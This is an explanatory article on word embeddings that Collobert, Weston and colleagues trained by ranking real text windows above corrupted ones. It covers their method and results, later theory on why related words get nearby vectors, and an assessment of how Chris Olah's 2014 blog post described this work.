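# Word embeddings trained to tell real phrases from corrupted ones, and Chris Olah's 2014 account of them

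## How does a network learn word vectors by telling real phrases from corrupted ones?

A word embedding, or word vector, is a list of numbers that represents a word inside a neural network. The network learns these numbers during training, and words used in similar ways tend to get similar vectors. Between about 2008 and 2011, Ronan Collobert, Jason Weston and several colleagues, most of them at NEC Laboratories America in Princeton, produced embeddings by training a network to tell real text from corrupted text. They took real snippets, made a corrupted copy of each by replacing one word with a random one, and trained the network to give the real snippet a higher score. Related words ended up with similar vectors, though no one had told the network which words were related. In July 2014, the machine learning researcher Chris Olah discussed this result in a blog post, "Deep Learning, NLP,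 and Representations" (NLP is natural language processing, the use of computers to work with human language). He presented it as a sign that networks learn representations that other tasks can reuse.

Collobert, Weston and colleagues (2011) give the fullest account of the method in *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch*. They wanted a single network that could label words in sentences, for instance as nouns or as names of people, without features designed by linguists. But labelled text was scarce. In their labelled Wall Street Journal articles, the most common 15% of distinct words made up about 90% of the text, so most words appeared too rarely for a network to learn much about them. Unlabelled text was nearly unlimited, and the corruption task gave them a way to use it.

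### From words to vectors

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Its inputs and outputs are numbers, so words must be converted first. The simplest way is to replace each word with its position in a dictionary. In the 2011 dictionary, which runs from common words to rare ones, "France" is word 454 and "Xbox" is word 6909. This index identifies the word but gives almost no other information about it; word 455, for example, has no particular connection with France.

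The first layer of the network therefore replaces each index with a vector. It stores these vectors in a matrix W, the lookup table, which has one column for every word in the dictionary. To look up word 454, the program copies column 454. Collobert and colleagues used columns of 50 numbers, so a dictionary of 100,000 words needs a table of five million numbers. The rest of the network, in the version they trained on unlabelled text, has only about 60,000 parameters, so nearly all the numbers the network learns are in the table.

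The columns of W start as random numbers, and training improves them by gradient descent. A formula called the loss measures how badly the network has done on an example. Calculus gives the slope of the loss for each parameter, meaning how fast the loss would rise or fall if that one number changed slightly. The program then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and goes on to the next example. The parameters include the entries of W, but each example changes only the columns for the words it contains.

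### One training step

A window is a run of consecutive words from a text, such as "cat sat on the mat". The 2011 networks used longer windows, but five words are easier to follow. The program looks up the five words' vectors and joins them in order into one list of 250 numbers, so the network can treat "cat" in first place differently from "cat" in last place.

The list then goes through a layer of 100 units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the 250 numbers and clips the result to between −1 and 1. A final weighted sum of the 100 results gives the window x a single score, f(x).

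Next comes the corruption. The program removes the central word, "on", and puts in a word drawn at random from the dictionary, say "purple". It scores "cat sat purple the mat" with the same weights and the same lookup table. If w is the random word, x^(w) denotes the corrupted window and f(x^(w)) its score. The loss for the pair is

max(0, 1 − f(x) + f(x^(w))).

Suppose the genuine window scores 1.3 and the corrupted one 0.9. The loss is 1 − 1.3 + 0.9 = 0.6, because the genuine window leads by only 0.4 and the loss is zero only when the lead is at least 1. With scores of 1.3 and 0.3, the lead is exactly 1, the loss is zero, and nothing in the network changes. A wider lead also gives zero. This is a ranking loss because it penalizes the network only when the genuine window doesn't score far enough above the corrupted one.

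While the loss is above zero, each training step adjusts the scorer's weights and six word vectors to push the genuine window's score up and the corrupted window's score down. The vector for "on" changes to raise the genuine score, and the vector for "purple" changes to lower the corrupted one. The other four words appear in both windows, so the update to each of their vectors is the sum of two changes, which may partly cancel.

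The loss depends only on the difference between the real and corrupted phrases' scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves it unchanged. A score of 1.3 is therefore not a probability, and it doesn't by itself classify a phrase as real, because training sets no threshold for that.

The full criterion sums this loss over every window x in the corpus and every word w in the dictionary. For 631 million words of text and 100,000 dictionary words, that is about 63 trillion pairs, far too many to compute. So at each step the program draws one window and one replacement word at random and updates the network on that pair. Some replacements make good English ("cat sat by the mat"), but training still pushes the network to score them low. This should be rare with a large dictionary, and if the good phrase occurs in the corpus, it will also be used as a genuine window.

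### Why ranking and not probabilities

Yoshua Bengio and Réjean Ducharme in 2001, and Holger Schwenk and Jean-Luc Gauvain in 2002, had already trained neural networks to model language by estimating the probability of a word given the words before it. Collobert and colleagues had two objections to doing the same.

One reason for using a ranking loss was that it takes less computation. Probabilities must add up to 1, so to give the probability of a single word, the network must score every word in the dictionary and divide by the total. With 100,000 words, that means 100,000 scores for each training example, unless one uses elaborate approximations. The ranking loss needs only two scores, one for the real phrase and one for the corrupted phrase. *Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour, Collobert and Weston, 2009) gives the same reason, noting that one sampled counter-example is enough.

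Collobert and colleagues also objected to the usual measure of probability models, entropy, which is roughly the number of bits a model needs per character of text. The most common phrases largely determine its value. They point out that people guessing the next letter and simple statistical models differ by only about 0.2 bits per character, and that small difference has to reflect whatever people know about grammar and the world that the simple models lack. They argue that a rare but correct phrase matters as much as a common one for learning syntax.

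The argument about computation holds up well for the computers of the time. The argument about common phrases is only partly right, since a program that draws windows from running text will still draw common phrases more often. The margin limits their effect, because a common phrase stops contributing to training once it scores at least 1 higher than its corrupted copies.

In *A Unified Architecture for Natural Language Processing*, the first paper on the method, Collobert and Weston (2008) noted that their network used the words on both sides of the target, while the probability models used only the words before it. They suggested that this might be why earlier researchers had never obtained good embeddings. Later work counts against that explanation. In *Word representations*, Turian, Ratinov and Bengio (2010) corrupted the last word of each window, so their network also had only the preceding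 words as context, and the resulting vectors still improved the accuracy of existing language software.

### The actual training runs

Collobert and colleagues report two language models. They trained the first on all of English Wikipedia as of November 2007, about 631 million words. They put the text in lower case, recorded capital letters separately, and replaced any word outside the dictionary with a single "rare word" symbol. Each window was 11 words long, with five words on either side of the word to be replaced. They began with a dictionary of the 5,000 most common words, then increased it to 10,000, 30,000, 50,000 and finally 100,000, starting each network from the previous one's word vectors. Training took about four weeks.

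The second model started from the first one's vectors and trained for three more weeks with a dictionary of 130,000 words. Its corpus had 852 million words, of which 221 million came from Reuters news and the rest from Wikipedia.

Training took too long for the team to search systematically for good settings, so they used a method they called breeding. They trained a few networks with different settings for several days, kept the ones with the lowest ranking loss on a million held-out words, and then trained slightly altered copies of those. They thought many other settings would have done almost as well.

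The growing dictionary began as a way to save time, but there is some evidence that it also improves the result. Bengio and colleagues trained one network on a 20,000-word dictionary from the start, and another on a dictionary that grew by 5,000 words with each pass through Wikipedia. They checked how high each network ranked the true last word of unseen windows among all 20,000 candidates. The average logarithm of the rank was 2.83 for the fixed dictionary and 2.78 for the growing one (lower is better), a statistically significant but small difference.

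### Eleven words or five?

The models published in 2011 used windows of 11 words and learned to rank a real window above a corrupted one. Popular retellings, including Olah's simplified one, are wrong about these models on both points, because they describe a network that decides whether a single 5-gram, a window of five words, is valid.

The yes-or-no version comes partly from Collobert and Weston, who invented the task. In 2008 they introduced it as a "two-class" problem, in which the network decides whether the middle word belongs with its context, but a few lines later they gave the ranking loss, which is what they used. Their first model had 11-word windows and a dictionary of 30,000 words, and took about a week to train on one computer.

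The history of the five-word windows is more complicated. Léon Bottou, a co-author of the 2011 article, described the work that same year in his essay *From Machine Learning to Machine Reasoning*. He says only that the language model used sequences of fixed length with the central word replaced (Bottou, 2011). The five-word segments mentioned later in the essay belong to a different experiment, by a student named Vincent Etter.

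In *Semantic Vector Machines*, a master's thesis written during six months at NEC under Collobert's supervision, Etter (2009) tried to compress a whole phrase into one vector. The network merged the phrase's vectors two at a time into a single list of 50 numbers. Etter first trained it to reconstruct the original words from that list. It became fairly good at this, but the word vectors made no sense, as if they had never moved from their random starting points. Etter suspected that the network had found some trick for packing its inputs together. He then trained it to score the compressed phrase at least 1 point higher than a version with one word replaced at random. With five-word windows and a dictionary of only 1,000 words, the real phrase ranked about 25th on average among all the versions made by changing one word, and related words had moved close together. The results were no different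 when the replaced word was always the last one than when it could be any of the five.

This suggests that the choice of task matters, since the same text had given useless vectors under reconstruction. According to Bottou, however, the 1,000 words started from the embeddings that Collobert's team had already trained. Etter does not mention this when describing the ranking runs. If Bottou is right, the evidence is weaker, because some of the order among the vectors was there before the ranking began.

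Other researchers did train on 5-grams from scratch. Bengio and colleagues used them in the test of growing dictionaries, and Turian and colleagues used them on Reuters news. So did Al-Rfou, Perozzi and Skiena (2013), in *Polyglot*, who produced embeddings for 117 languages from their Wikipedias. They kept the scorer down to 32 units in the hope of forcing more of the information into the lookup table. (The loss formula printed in their paper has the two scores the wrong way round, but their description in words is the usual one.)

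| System | Words in window | Word replaced | Dictionary | Numbers per vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collobert and Weston, 2008 | 11 | middle | 30,000 | 15, 50 or 100 |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2009 | 5 | last | up to 20,000 | 50 |
| Etter, 2009 (main runs) | 5 | last, or any | 1,000 | 50 |
| Turian and colleagues, 2010 | 5 | last | 269,000 | 25 to 200 |
| Collobert and colleagues, 2011 | 11 | middle | up to 130,000 | 50 |
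| Al-Rfou and colleagues, 2013 | 5 | middle | 100,000 per language | 64 |

All six used a ranking loss with a margin of 1.

Turian and colleagues also worked out how the procedure affects rare words. After cleaning, their corpus had 37 million words of running text and 269,000 different words. On each pass through the text, a word that occurs once appears in five genuine windows and is used as the random replacement about 138 times. Its vector therefore gets few updates, and most of them come from phrases in which the word does not belong. They found that training was slow unless they updated the vectors in steps at least a thousand times larger than those for the scorer's weights. Even after 50 passes, the vectors of rare words had not moved far from where they started.

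## Do the vectors capture meaning, and why would they?

A quick way to see what training did to a word's vector is to list its nearest neighbours, the words whose vectors lie closest to it. Collobert and colleagues did this for six words picked at random, using two sets of vectors. The first set came from a network that had never met the corruption task. It learned its lookup table while training on semantic role labelling, which means marking who did what to whom in a sentence. The second set came from their first Wikipedia language model. These are the four closest words in each case:

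| Word | After role labelling only | After training on corrupted windows |
|---|---|---|
| France | persuade, faw, Blackstock, Giorgi | Austria, Belgium, Germany, Italy |
| Jesus | thickets, Savary, sympathetic, JFK | God, Sati, Christ, Satan |
| Xbox | decadent, divo, Verus, oxide | Amiga, PlayStation, MSX, iPod |
| reddish | widescreen, antica, shabby, awe | greenish, bluish, pinkish, purplish |
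| scratched | odd, Anchieta, emigration, marking | nailed, smashed, punched, popped |
| megabits | PPA, Uddin, biologically, kayak | octets, mb/s, bit/s, baud |

Unlike the second column, which looks like noise, the third has a clear pattern. Nine of the ten nearest neighbours of "reddish" end in "-ish". The network receives only each word's position in the dictionary, not its spelling, so it can only have grouped these words by where they occur in text.

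But the comparison doesn't show that the corruption task is better than role labelling at producing such vectors, because the two networks were trained on very different amounts of text. The role-labelling data contains 950,028 words, fewer than ten for each of the 100,000 vectors in the table. The Wikipedia model was trained on 631 million, more than 600 times as many. Collobert and colleagues took the poor neighbours as a sign that they needed much more data. They don't report training a network on corrupted windows from the same 950,028 words, which would be needed to isolate the effect of the task.

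### Did the vectors help with other tasks?

Collobert and colleagues then tested whether the vectors helped with other tasks. They copied the language models' vectors into the lookup tables of four labelling networks and trained those networks on labelled data as before. This training could still change the vectors. The four tasks were tagging parts of speech, marking short phrases such as noun phrases (chunking), finding names of people, places and organisations, and labelling semantic roles.

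| Task | Random starting vectors | First model's vectors | Second, larger model's vectors | Established system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 96.37 | 97.10 | 97.20 | 97.24 |
| Chunking | 90.33 | 93.65 | 93.63 | 94.29 |
| Named entities | 81.47 | 87.58 | 88.67 | 89.31 |
| Semantic roles | 70.99 | 73.84 | 74.15 | 77.92 |

The first row gives the percentage of words tagged correctly. The other rows give F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of the network's labelled segments that are right with the share of the true segments it finds. All the networks used a sentence-level criterion, which scores the whole sequence of labels, so the network can learn which labels tend to follow which.

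Scores improved on every task, and most on named entities, where the shortfall from a perfect score fell by almost 40%. Some of the larger model's extra gain may have come from adding Reuters text to Wikipedia in its training data, since the named-entity benchmark also consists of Reuters news. For semantic roles, the vectors added only about 3 points, while switching from labelling each word separately to the sentence-level criterion had added more than 15. That seems reasonable, since a word's role depends on its relation to a particular verb, which a single fixed vector for the word can't represent.

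These gains show that the vectors contain information other tasks can use. They are weaker evidence that related words lie close together, because a labelling network can use any pattern in the 50 numbers.

### How good are they as measures of similarity?

In *Don't count, predict!*, Baroni, Dinu and Kruszewski (2014) tested the distances directly. They compared 48 configurations of word2vec, a faster embedding program from 2013, with 36 count-based models. A count-based model counts how often each word occurs near every other word, reweights the counts, and sometimes compresses them into shorter vectors. They also tested vectors that Collobert had put online. They say these vectors were 100 numbers long and were trained for two months on Wikipedia with 11-word windows.

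Most of the tests in the table below compare the model's ratings of how similar or related two words are with people's ratings. The score is the correlation between the two sets of ratings, multiplied by 100. The model's rating is the cosine of the angle between the two words' vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. The last two rows give the percentage of correct answers. "Best" and "worst" refer to the single configurations that did best and worst across all the tests.

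| Test | Collobert–Weston vectors | Best count-based | Best word2vec | Worst word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim353, all pairs | 48 | 62 | 73 | 60 |
| WordSim353, similar pairs | 61 | 70 | 78 | 73 |
| WordSim353, related pairs | 38 | 57 | 68 | 48 |
| MEN | 57 | 72 | 80 | 68 |
| TOEFL synonyms | 56 | 76 | 86 | 71 |
| Analogies | 11 | 43 | 67 | 27 |

The Collobert–Weston vectors do capture some meaning, since they beat the 25% that guessing would get on the TOEFL questions, which offer four possible synonyms. But on all 14 of the study's benchmarks, they scored below even the worst word2vec configuration, though above the worst count-based model. Baroni and colleagues point out that if they had treated these vectors as representative of trained embeddings in general, they would have concluded that counting works better.

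The ranking loss isn't necessarily the cause of this, because the word2vec models also had a larger and more varied corpus, longer vectors in every configuration, and, in the better configurations, a procedure for skipping very common words. Baroni and colleagues list several of these differences as possible causes but don't decide between them.

### Similar, related, or of the same kind?

"Similarity" covers several relations. "Coast" and "shore" are similar because they mean nearly the same thing. "Clothes" and "closet" are related but mean different things. The neighbours of "Jesus" fit neither description very well. "Christ" is another name for Jesus, "Satan" is an opponent, and Kali, Indra, Vishnu and Parvati, also in the top ten, are Hindu deities. All are names of religious figures, and they can fill the same gap in many sentences.

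The WordSim353 results fit this. The "similar" subset includes synonyms and words of the same category, such as "king" and "queen". The "related" subset has pairs such as "family" and "planning", which often occur together but can't replace each other. The Collobert–Weston vectors score 23 points higher on the first subset than on the second, compared with 10 points higher for the best word2vec model.

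Hill, Cho and colleagues (2015), in *Embedding Word Similarity with Neural Machine Translation*, studied how the training task affects which relation between words the vectors reflect. In the Collobert–Weston vectors, the closest words to "eaten" were "baked", "peeled" and "cooked", and the closest to "Britain" were "Luxembourg", "Belgium" and "Madrid". In GloVe, which builds embeddings from co-occurrence counts, the closest words to "Britain" were "Ireland", "Kingdom" and "Great". "Great" often appears right before "Britain", and "Kingdom" is part of "United Kingdom".

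They then tested the vectors on SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people had rated for similarity rather than association, so "clothes" and "closet" get a low rating. The Collobert–Weston vectors had a correlation of 0.28 with these ratings. On the 333 most strongly associated pairs, which include opposites such as "shrink" and "grow", the correlation was 0.07. English vectors from a network trained to translate into French scored 0.52 on the full set and 0.49 on the 333 pairs.

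This comparison controls for the text better than the one with role labelling. Hill and colleagues also trained word2vec and GloVe on the English half of the translation data, and the resulting vectors scored 0.29 and 0.32 on SimLex-999. Training them on up to 1.1 billion words of Wikipedia didn't close the gap. The translation network also had the French sentences, but those are part of what makes translation a different task. The gap probably exists because confusing "teacher" with "student" produces a wrong French sentence, while a network that only has to recognise plausible English can treat the two words as nearly interchangeable.

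The Collobert–Weston vectors do contain some information about opposites, though. Hill and colleagues trained a classifier to tell from two words' vectors whether the words were synonyms or antonyms. It was right 75% of the time with the Collobert–Weston vectors, compared with 79% and 74% with vectors from two translation networks. The distance between vectors therefore reflects only part of the information they contain.

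### Why shared contexts lead to nearby vectors

The usual explanation starts from the distributional hypothesis, which goes back to the linguist Zellig Harris and holds that words in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Baroni and colleagues reason that since similar words occur in similar contexts, a system that learns to predict contexts will give them similar vectors. This argument has a gap, although it sounds almost obvious.

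Take a window with its middle word missing, such as "exports from ___ to Germany". With the middle word's vector v written separately from the surrounding words, the score from the 100 clipped units is

f = c₁·clip(a₁·v + b₁) + … + c₁₀₀·clip(a₁₀₀·v + b₁₀₀) + a constant.

Here aₖ holds unit k's weights for the middle position, bₖ is what the surrounding words contribute to that unit, and cₖ is the unit's weight in the final score. Clipping can shrink a difference between two inputs but never enlarge it. So if u and v are the vectors of two candidate words,

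|f(u) − f(v)| ≤ L × (distance between u and v),

where L is the sum of |cₖ| times the length of aₖ over all the units. L is the same for every context. Two words with nearby vectors must therefore get similar scores everywhere, including in contexts where training has shown only one of them. If "Belgium" already scores well after "exports from", then placing "Austria" near "Belgium" makes it score well there too.

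Giving nearby vectors to words that are used in the same way also takes much less capacity than handling each word separately. Each word has only 50 numbers of its own, which have to produce suitable scores in thousands of contexts. The much smaller scorer serves the whole dictionary, so it can't store a separate list of contexts for each word. Collobert and colleagues had wanted similar words to have nearby vectors for a related reason. The network is a continuous function, so sentences made of nearby vectors will get similar labels.

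The inequality guarantees that nearby vectors get similar scores, but vectors that are far apart can get similar scores too. The loss doesn't measure the distance between two words. Once a unit has clipped its input, further changes to the vector may have no effect on that unit's output, and different combinations of units can add up to the same total.

Gradient descent doesn't directly pull them together either. If "Austria" and "Belgium" appear in the same context and the same units are unclipped, both vectors get the same update, so the distance between them doesn't change. They can still become neighbours, because both have moved far in the same direction while most other words have moved elsewhere.

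The ranking loss even contains a small force that separates interchangeable words. Suppose "Austria" occurs three times in some context and "Belgium" once, and let d be the lead of Austria's score over Belgium's there. When the program uses each word as the replacement for the other, the losses add up to

3·max(0, 1 − d) + max(0, 1 + d).

Equal scores (d = 0) give a total of 4, while a lead of 1 for "Austria" gives 2, the minimum. So training favours the more frequent word, even though both are good English. If they occur equally often, every lead between −1 and 1 gives the same total, so training still doesn't push the scores to be equal. With a large dictionary this matters little, because nearly all the other replacements are words that should score lower than either country.

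The distributional hypothesis itself also limits what the vectors can capture. Antonyms share many contexts, since "the soup is too hot" and "the soup is too cold" are equally ordinary sentences. Training a network only on which words fit where therefore does little to separate antonyms, which is consistent with the score of 0.07 on strongly associated pairs.

### Harris's gradings

Collobert and colleagues appealed to a different part of Harris's work to answer a worry about grammar. Linguists generally held that finding semantic roles requires knowing a sentence's hierarchical structure, which a scorer of fixed windows doesn't build. In 1968 Harris had described a way to discover grammatical relations by varying one word in a short sentence and grading how acceptable each version is. For instance, "the cat drank the milk" is more acceptable than "the rock drank the milk". If the same words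 produce the same grading in another sentence form ("the milk was drunk by the cat", "the milk was drunk by the rock"), that suggests a regular transformation links the two forms.

Harris's method resembles the corruption task in that both compare sentences that differ in one word. Collobert and colleagues concluded that the ranking criterion could in principle capture a good deal of syntax and meaning, but added that their own networks were probably too restricted to do so. The second point seems more important. Harris's method depends on comparing gradings across sentence forms, and the training never makes that comparison. He also graded sentences by acceptability, whereas in the Austria example the loss ranks two acceptable words by frequency.

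### What theorists have proved about related methods

Word2vec has a much more exact explanation. Its most popular version gives each word two vectors, w for when it is the word in question and c for when it is part of another word's context. Training uses real pairs, which are words that occur near each other in text, and k random pairs for each real one. The program estimates the probability that a pair is real as 1/(1 + e^(−w·c)), where w·c is the inner product, the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries.

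In 2014, Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out which inner products are best for this objective. If the vectors are long enough for every product to take its own value, one can optimise each pair separately. Setting the slope to zero gives

w·c = log[P(w, c) / (P(w)P(c))] − log k.

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words, which compares how often they occur together with how often they would by chance. For a pair that occurs together 20 times as often as chance, with k = 5, the best product is log 20 − log 5, or about 1.39.

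The argument is complete in this ideal case. Two words with the same PMI for every context must have the same product with every context vector. If the context vectors span the whole space, only one vector can give those products, so the two words have the same vector. But real vectors have only a few hundred numbers, far too few for every product to be set independently. Levy and Goldberg say they know of no formal proof that word2vec gives similar words a large inner product.

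Allen, Balažević and Hospedales, in *What the Vec?* (2019), connected PMI to the different kinds of similarity. In their account, two words are related if they occur together more often than chance, and similar if they have nearly the same distribution of surrounding words. They justified cosine as a measure of similarity because words that share more associations have a smaller angle between their vectors. They found that ordinary straight-line distance "shows no obvious meaning". The neighbour lists for "France" and "Jesus" use straight-line distance, which Collobert and colleagues say they chose arbitrarily.

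What happens with vectors of realistic length was unclear until Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, solved a close approximation of word2vec. They replaced its loss with a simpler polynomial and chose convenient weights for the word pairs. Training then amounts to approximating a table with the entries

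M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)],

which measure how far two words' co-occurrence departs from chance. Starting from very small random vectors, the model learns the table's main directions of variation one at a time, the strongest first. On Wikipedia the first three corresponded roughly to biography, government and geography. Vectors computed straight from the table got 66.3% of analogies right, against 68.0% for word2vec itself. Compressing the PMI table in the standard way gave 8.4%, because PMI runs off towards minus infinity for pairs that hardly ever meet and the compression spends its effort on them.

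The analogies are sums such as king − man + woman ≈ queen. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues, 2025) explains them by treating a word as a set of yes-or-no attributes (royal or not, feminine or not), each of which independently affects which words appear near it. The PMI of two words is then a sum of one term per attribute. The main directions of the PMI matrix follow the attributes, so adding and subtracting attributes corresponds to adding and subtracting vectors. The model also explains why an analogy survives even when every co-occurrence of the pairs that exemplify it is removed from the corpus, because all the other words still show the same pattern.

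*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, by Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), extends this to attributes that vary continuously. How often two months are mentioned together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. The theory predicts that the months' vectors will therefore lie roughly on a circle, and the researchers found such circles in word embeddings and inside large language models.

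None of these results covers the ranking loss. The 2025 analysis of word2vec can be extended to other losses that are differentiable functions of inner products and have separate terms for real and random pairs. Collobert and Weston's loss combines the real and corrupted scores in a single term, which isn't differentiable at the margin. One could easily smooth it there, but the larger obstacle is that the score isn't an inner product of two vectors. It comes from a layer of clipped units that takes 11 words in order as input. The same context statistics probably explain why France is grouped with Austria, but the finer geometry may not carry over, since the vectors Collobert put online got only 11% of the analogies right.

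## What did Olah's 2014 post argue from these vectors?

Olah used word vectors to help explain why deep neural networks, meaning networks with many layers, worked so well. By 2014, they had overtaken older methods at recognising images and were starting to do the same with speech. He argued that training leads them to find good ways of representing data. He presented this as a view already popular among researchers, which he wanted to make accessible.

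Olah first discussed a theorem that people often quoted as an explanation. A network with a single hidden layer (one layer of units between the input and the output) can approximate any function if it has enough units. Olah showed why this is true for a simple network whose inputs are all 0 or 1. The network has one hidden unit for every possible combination of inputs, and each unit switches on only for its own combination. Each unit's connection to the output is set to produce the right answer for that combination.

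Such a network is just a lookup table. It needs 2ⁿ hidden units for n inputs, or about a billion for 30 inputs, though Olah noted that in practice one unit can often cover several combinations. His main complaint was that a lookup table can hold the right answer for every training example and still give nonsense for the next input. The theorem shows that a network can fit its training data, but it doesn't explain why networks also do well on data they haven't seen.

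### Why nearby vectors help

Olah's main example was word embeddings. He described a simplified corruption task, where the network should output 1 for "cat sat on the mat" and 0 for "cat sat song the mat". The network has two modules, the lookup table W and a second network R, which takes the five word vectors and classifies the phrase as real or corrupted. The diagram of the two modules came from Bottou. Olah said that the task hardly mattered in itself and that its whole point was to learn W.

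A dictionary of 100,000 words allows 10²⁵ different five-word phrases, but the Wikipedia text that Collobert's team used contains fewer than a billion. If a network learned about each phrase separately, training on that text would give it almost no information about phrases that don't appear in it.

If similar words have nearby vectors, training on "the wall is blue" should also raise R's score for "the wall is red", and even for "the ceiling is red". If every word in a five-word phrase had ten acceptable substitutes with nearby vectors, training on that phrase would raise R's score for 100,000 others. This is why Olah said the benefit grows exponentially with the number of words. W is also a lookup table, but it has one entry per word instead of one per phrase, and R can combine the entries in ways that never occurred in training.

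Olah guessed that the network gives "red" and "blue" similar vectors because it often learns that "the wall is blue" is valid before it sees "the wall is red", and moving "red" closer to "blue" then improves its performance. This only partly explains the similarity, because other moves would improve performance too.

### Analogies from a different network

Olah used a table and a map to show that similar words end up close together. The table, from Collobert and colleagues, listed the nearest neighbours of words. The map, from Turian and colleagues, had numbers in one region and jobs in another. They had drawn it with t-SNE, which places high-dimensional vectors on a flat page while trying to keep close neighbours together.

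Olah then described analogies as differences between vectors, with "woman" minus "man" roughly equal to "aunt" minus "uncle". He thought the corruption task might explain this. If half the phrases contain a random word, then "she is the uncle" is probably one of the corrupted ones, so encoding gender consistently helps the network. But more complicated relationships also appeared as differences between vectors, which he called "almost miraculous".

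The analogy results, however, came from Tomas Mikolov and colleagues, the developers of word2vec, who had trained their vectors differently. Olah told readers that he "won't distinguish between different approaches", which does little harm to his general point about similar words but matters more for the analogies. His explanation was about the corruption task, and the vectors Collobert trained on that task did badly on analogies in Baroni's tests.

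A version of the explanation may still be right, since "she" appears near "aunt" more often than near "uncle" in ordinary text, and any method that learns from context can pick this up. The pattern is also less exact than the equations suggest. In *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, Fournier and Dunbar (2021) say that many kinds of embedding encode such regularities only "weakly"; for example, the difference between "jump" and "jumped" points in a similar direction to the difference between "walk" and "walked".

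Olah's main point was that all these properties were side effects that had "popped out of the optimization process". *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines* (2023) later gave theoretical support for this. It analyses a model whose training only pulls together the vectors of words that occur near each other and pushes other vectors apart. This is enough to produce the parallel differences, though the training objective includes nothing about analogies.

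### Do the vectors need a deep network?

Eight days after Olah's post, a researcher who writes the blog lo-tho reviewed it in *More Distributed Vectors* (2014). The reviewer called it "quite good" but objected that it encouraged people to think such vectors must come from deep learning. The reviewer thought the trend was toward simpler networks, which train faster and can therefore learn from more text. The reviewer's own group was making word vectors by adding together random starting vectors, without training a neural network. The results seemed close to word2vec's, though the group hadn't yet compared them directly.

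The objection about depth is correct. Collobert's scorer had only one hidden layer, while word2vec and the simplified version of it that Karkada and colleagues solved have none. These results show that a network can learn a useful representation without anyone specifying it, but not what additional layers contribute, which one would need to know to explain why deep networks had done so well on images.

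Olah wrote that researchers in NLP and linguistics had other criticisms. They disputed the conclusions people drew from these results and how the methods compared with other techniques. He said he didn't feel qualified to set out their concerns and invited critics to do so in the comments.

### One representation for several uses

Olah also argued that a word embedding W learned by one network can be used by another network for a different task, whatever the networks' depth. He called this one of the major tricks of deep learning, known as pretraining, transfer learning or multi-task learning depending on the details. For example, Collobert's team used it to improve results on tagging and named-entity recognition. Olah then reversed the idea and asked whether several kinds of data could share one representation.

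Olah's first example was a set of English and Chinese word vectors in a single space. It came from *Bilingual Word Embeddings for Phrase-Based Machine Translation* (Zou, Socher and colleagues, 2013), though he credited it to "Socher et al." Zou and colleagues started with existing English vectors and a large collection of translated sentences, in which a program had matched each Chinese word with its likely English counterparts. If the program had matched a Chinese word with "lake" three times and "pond" once, the word's starting vector would be roughly three quarters of the "lake" vector plus a quarter of the "pond" vector.

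They then trained the Chinese vectors on Chinese news text, using Collobert and Weston's ranking loss with some added information about the whole document. A second term in the loss kept each Chinese word near its English translations:

total loss = ranking loss + 50 × ‖V_zh − A·V_en‖².

V_zh and V_en are the tables of Chinese and English vectors, and each row of A gives the fraction of one Chinese word's matches that went to each English word. The second term is therefore the sum of the squared distances between each Chinese word's vector and the weighted average of its English translations' vectors. Training took about 19 days for 100,000 words.

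| Test of the Chinese vectors | Starting vectors | Trained without the translation term | Trained with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people's similarity ratings (correlation × 100) | 52.9 | 59.3 | 60.8 |
| Named entities (F1, from 0 to 1) | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Errors in matching words across languages (lower is better) | not given | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Chinese–English translation (BLEU) | 30.31 | 30.40 | 30.49 |

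BLEU measures how far a program's translations overlap with human ones, on a scale up to 100. The translation system scored 30.01 without any of these vectors. Zou and colleagues called their gain of 0.48 "modest", since the score of a similar system had a standard deviation of 0.29. The translation term helped a little with similarity and more with matching words, but it made the vectors worse at finding names, so a shared space can hurt performance on tasks in one language.

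Olah was most interested that words ended up near their translations even when the network had not had those pairs to learn from. He suggested that the two languages have a similar "shape", so lining them up at enough points makes the other points line up too. Zou's experiment doesn't test this well. The Chinese vectors began as averages of English ones, so they had much of the English shape from the start. The team also measured word matching on sentences from the translation system's training data, which had supplied the matches for A. They report no test on translation pairs deliberately held back.

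### Pictures of cats

Olah's second example put images and words in the same space. In *Zero-Shot Learning Through Cross-Modal Transfer*, Socher, Ganjoo and colleagues (2013) used small colour photographs from ten classes, such as dogs, horses and cars. They left two classes out of training and tested whether the system could still recognise those two.

The program turns each photograph into 12,800 numbers that describe its visual features. A matrix θ converts these into 50 numbers, as many as in a word vector. Training adjusts θ to minimise the squared distance ‖w − θx‖², where x is the list of features and w is the vector for the class name, so that pictures of dogs land near the vector for "dog", pictures of cars near "car", and so on for the eight known classes.

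When the team left out cats and trucks, pictures of cats landed nearest to "dog" and "horse" and far from "car" and "ship". Olah wrote that they landed "close to the 'cat' vector", but Socher and colleagues say the two unknown classes had no word vectors close by. The system could still tell cats from trucks, because a picture that lands near "dog" is nearer to "cat" than to "truck". Its accuracy in choosing between two unknown classes reached 90%, compared with 50% for guessing.

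The result depends heavily on which classes are missing. When cats and dogs were both left out, accuracy fell close to chance, because no remaining class was similar enough to show where either should go. Recognising an unknown class was also much harder when the known ones were possible answers. In that case, the program first checked whether a picture had landed unusually far from all the known classes, and considered the unknown ones only if it had. With the cut-off set so that it got 70% of pictures from known classes right, it got 15% to 30% of those from unknown classes right, compared with 10% for guessing.

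A Google group built a much larger system, DeViSE, with 1,000 known classes. According to a reviewer for the NIPS conference, the group took a network that had won a major image-recognition contest and replaced its output layer with a linear map to word2vec-style word vectors. DeViSE was slightly less accurate than the original network on the known classes, but its mistakes tended to be more sensible. When tested on thousands of labels that the image network had never seen, it included the correct one among its top guesses in up to 18% of cases.

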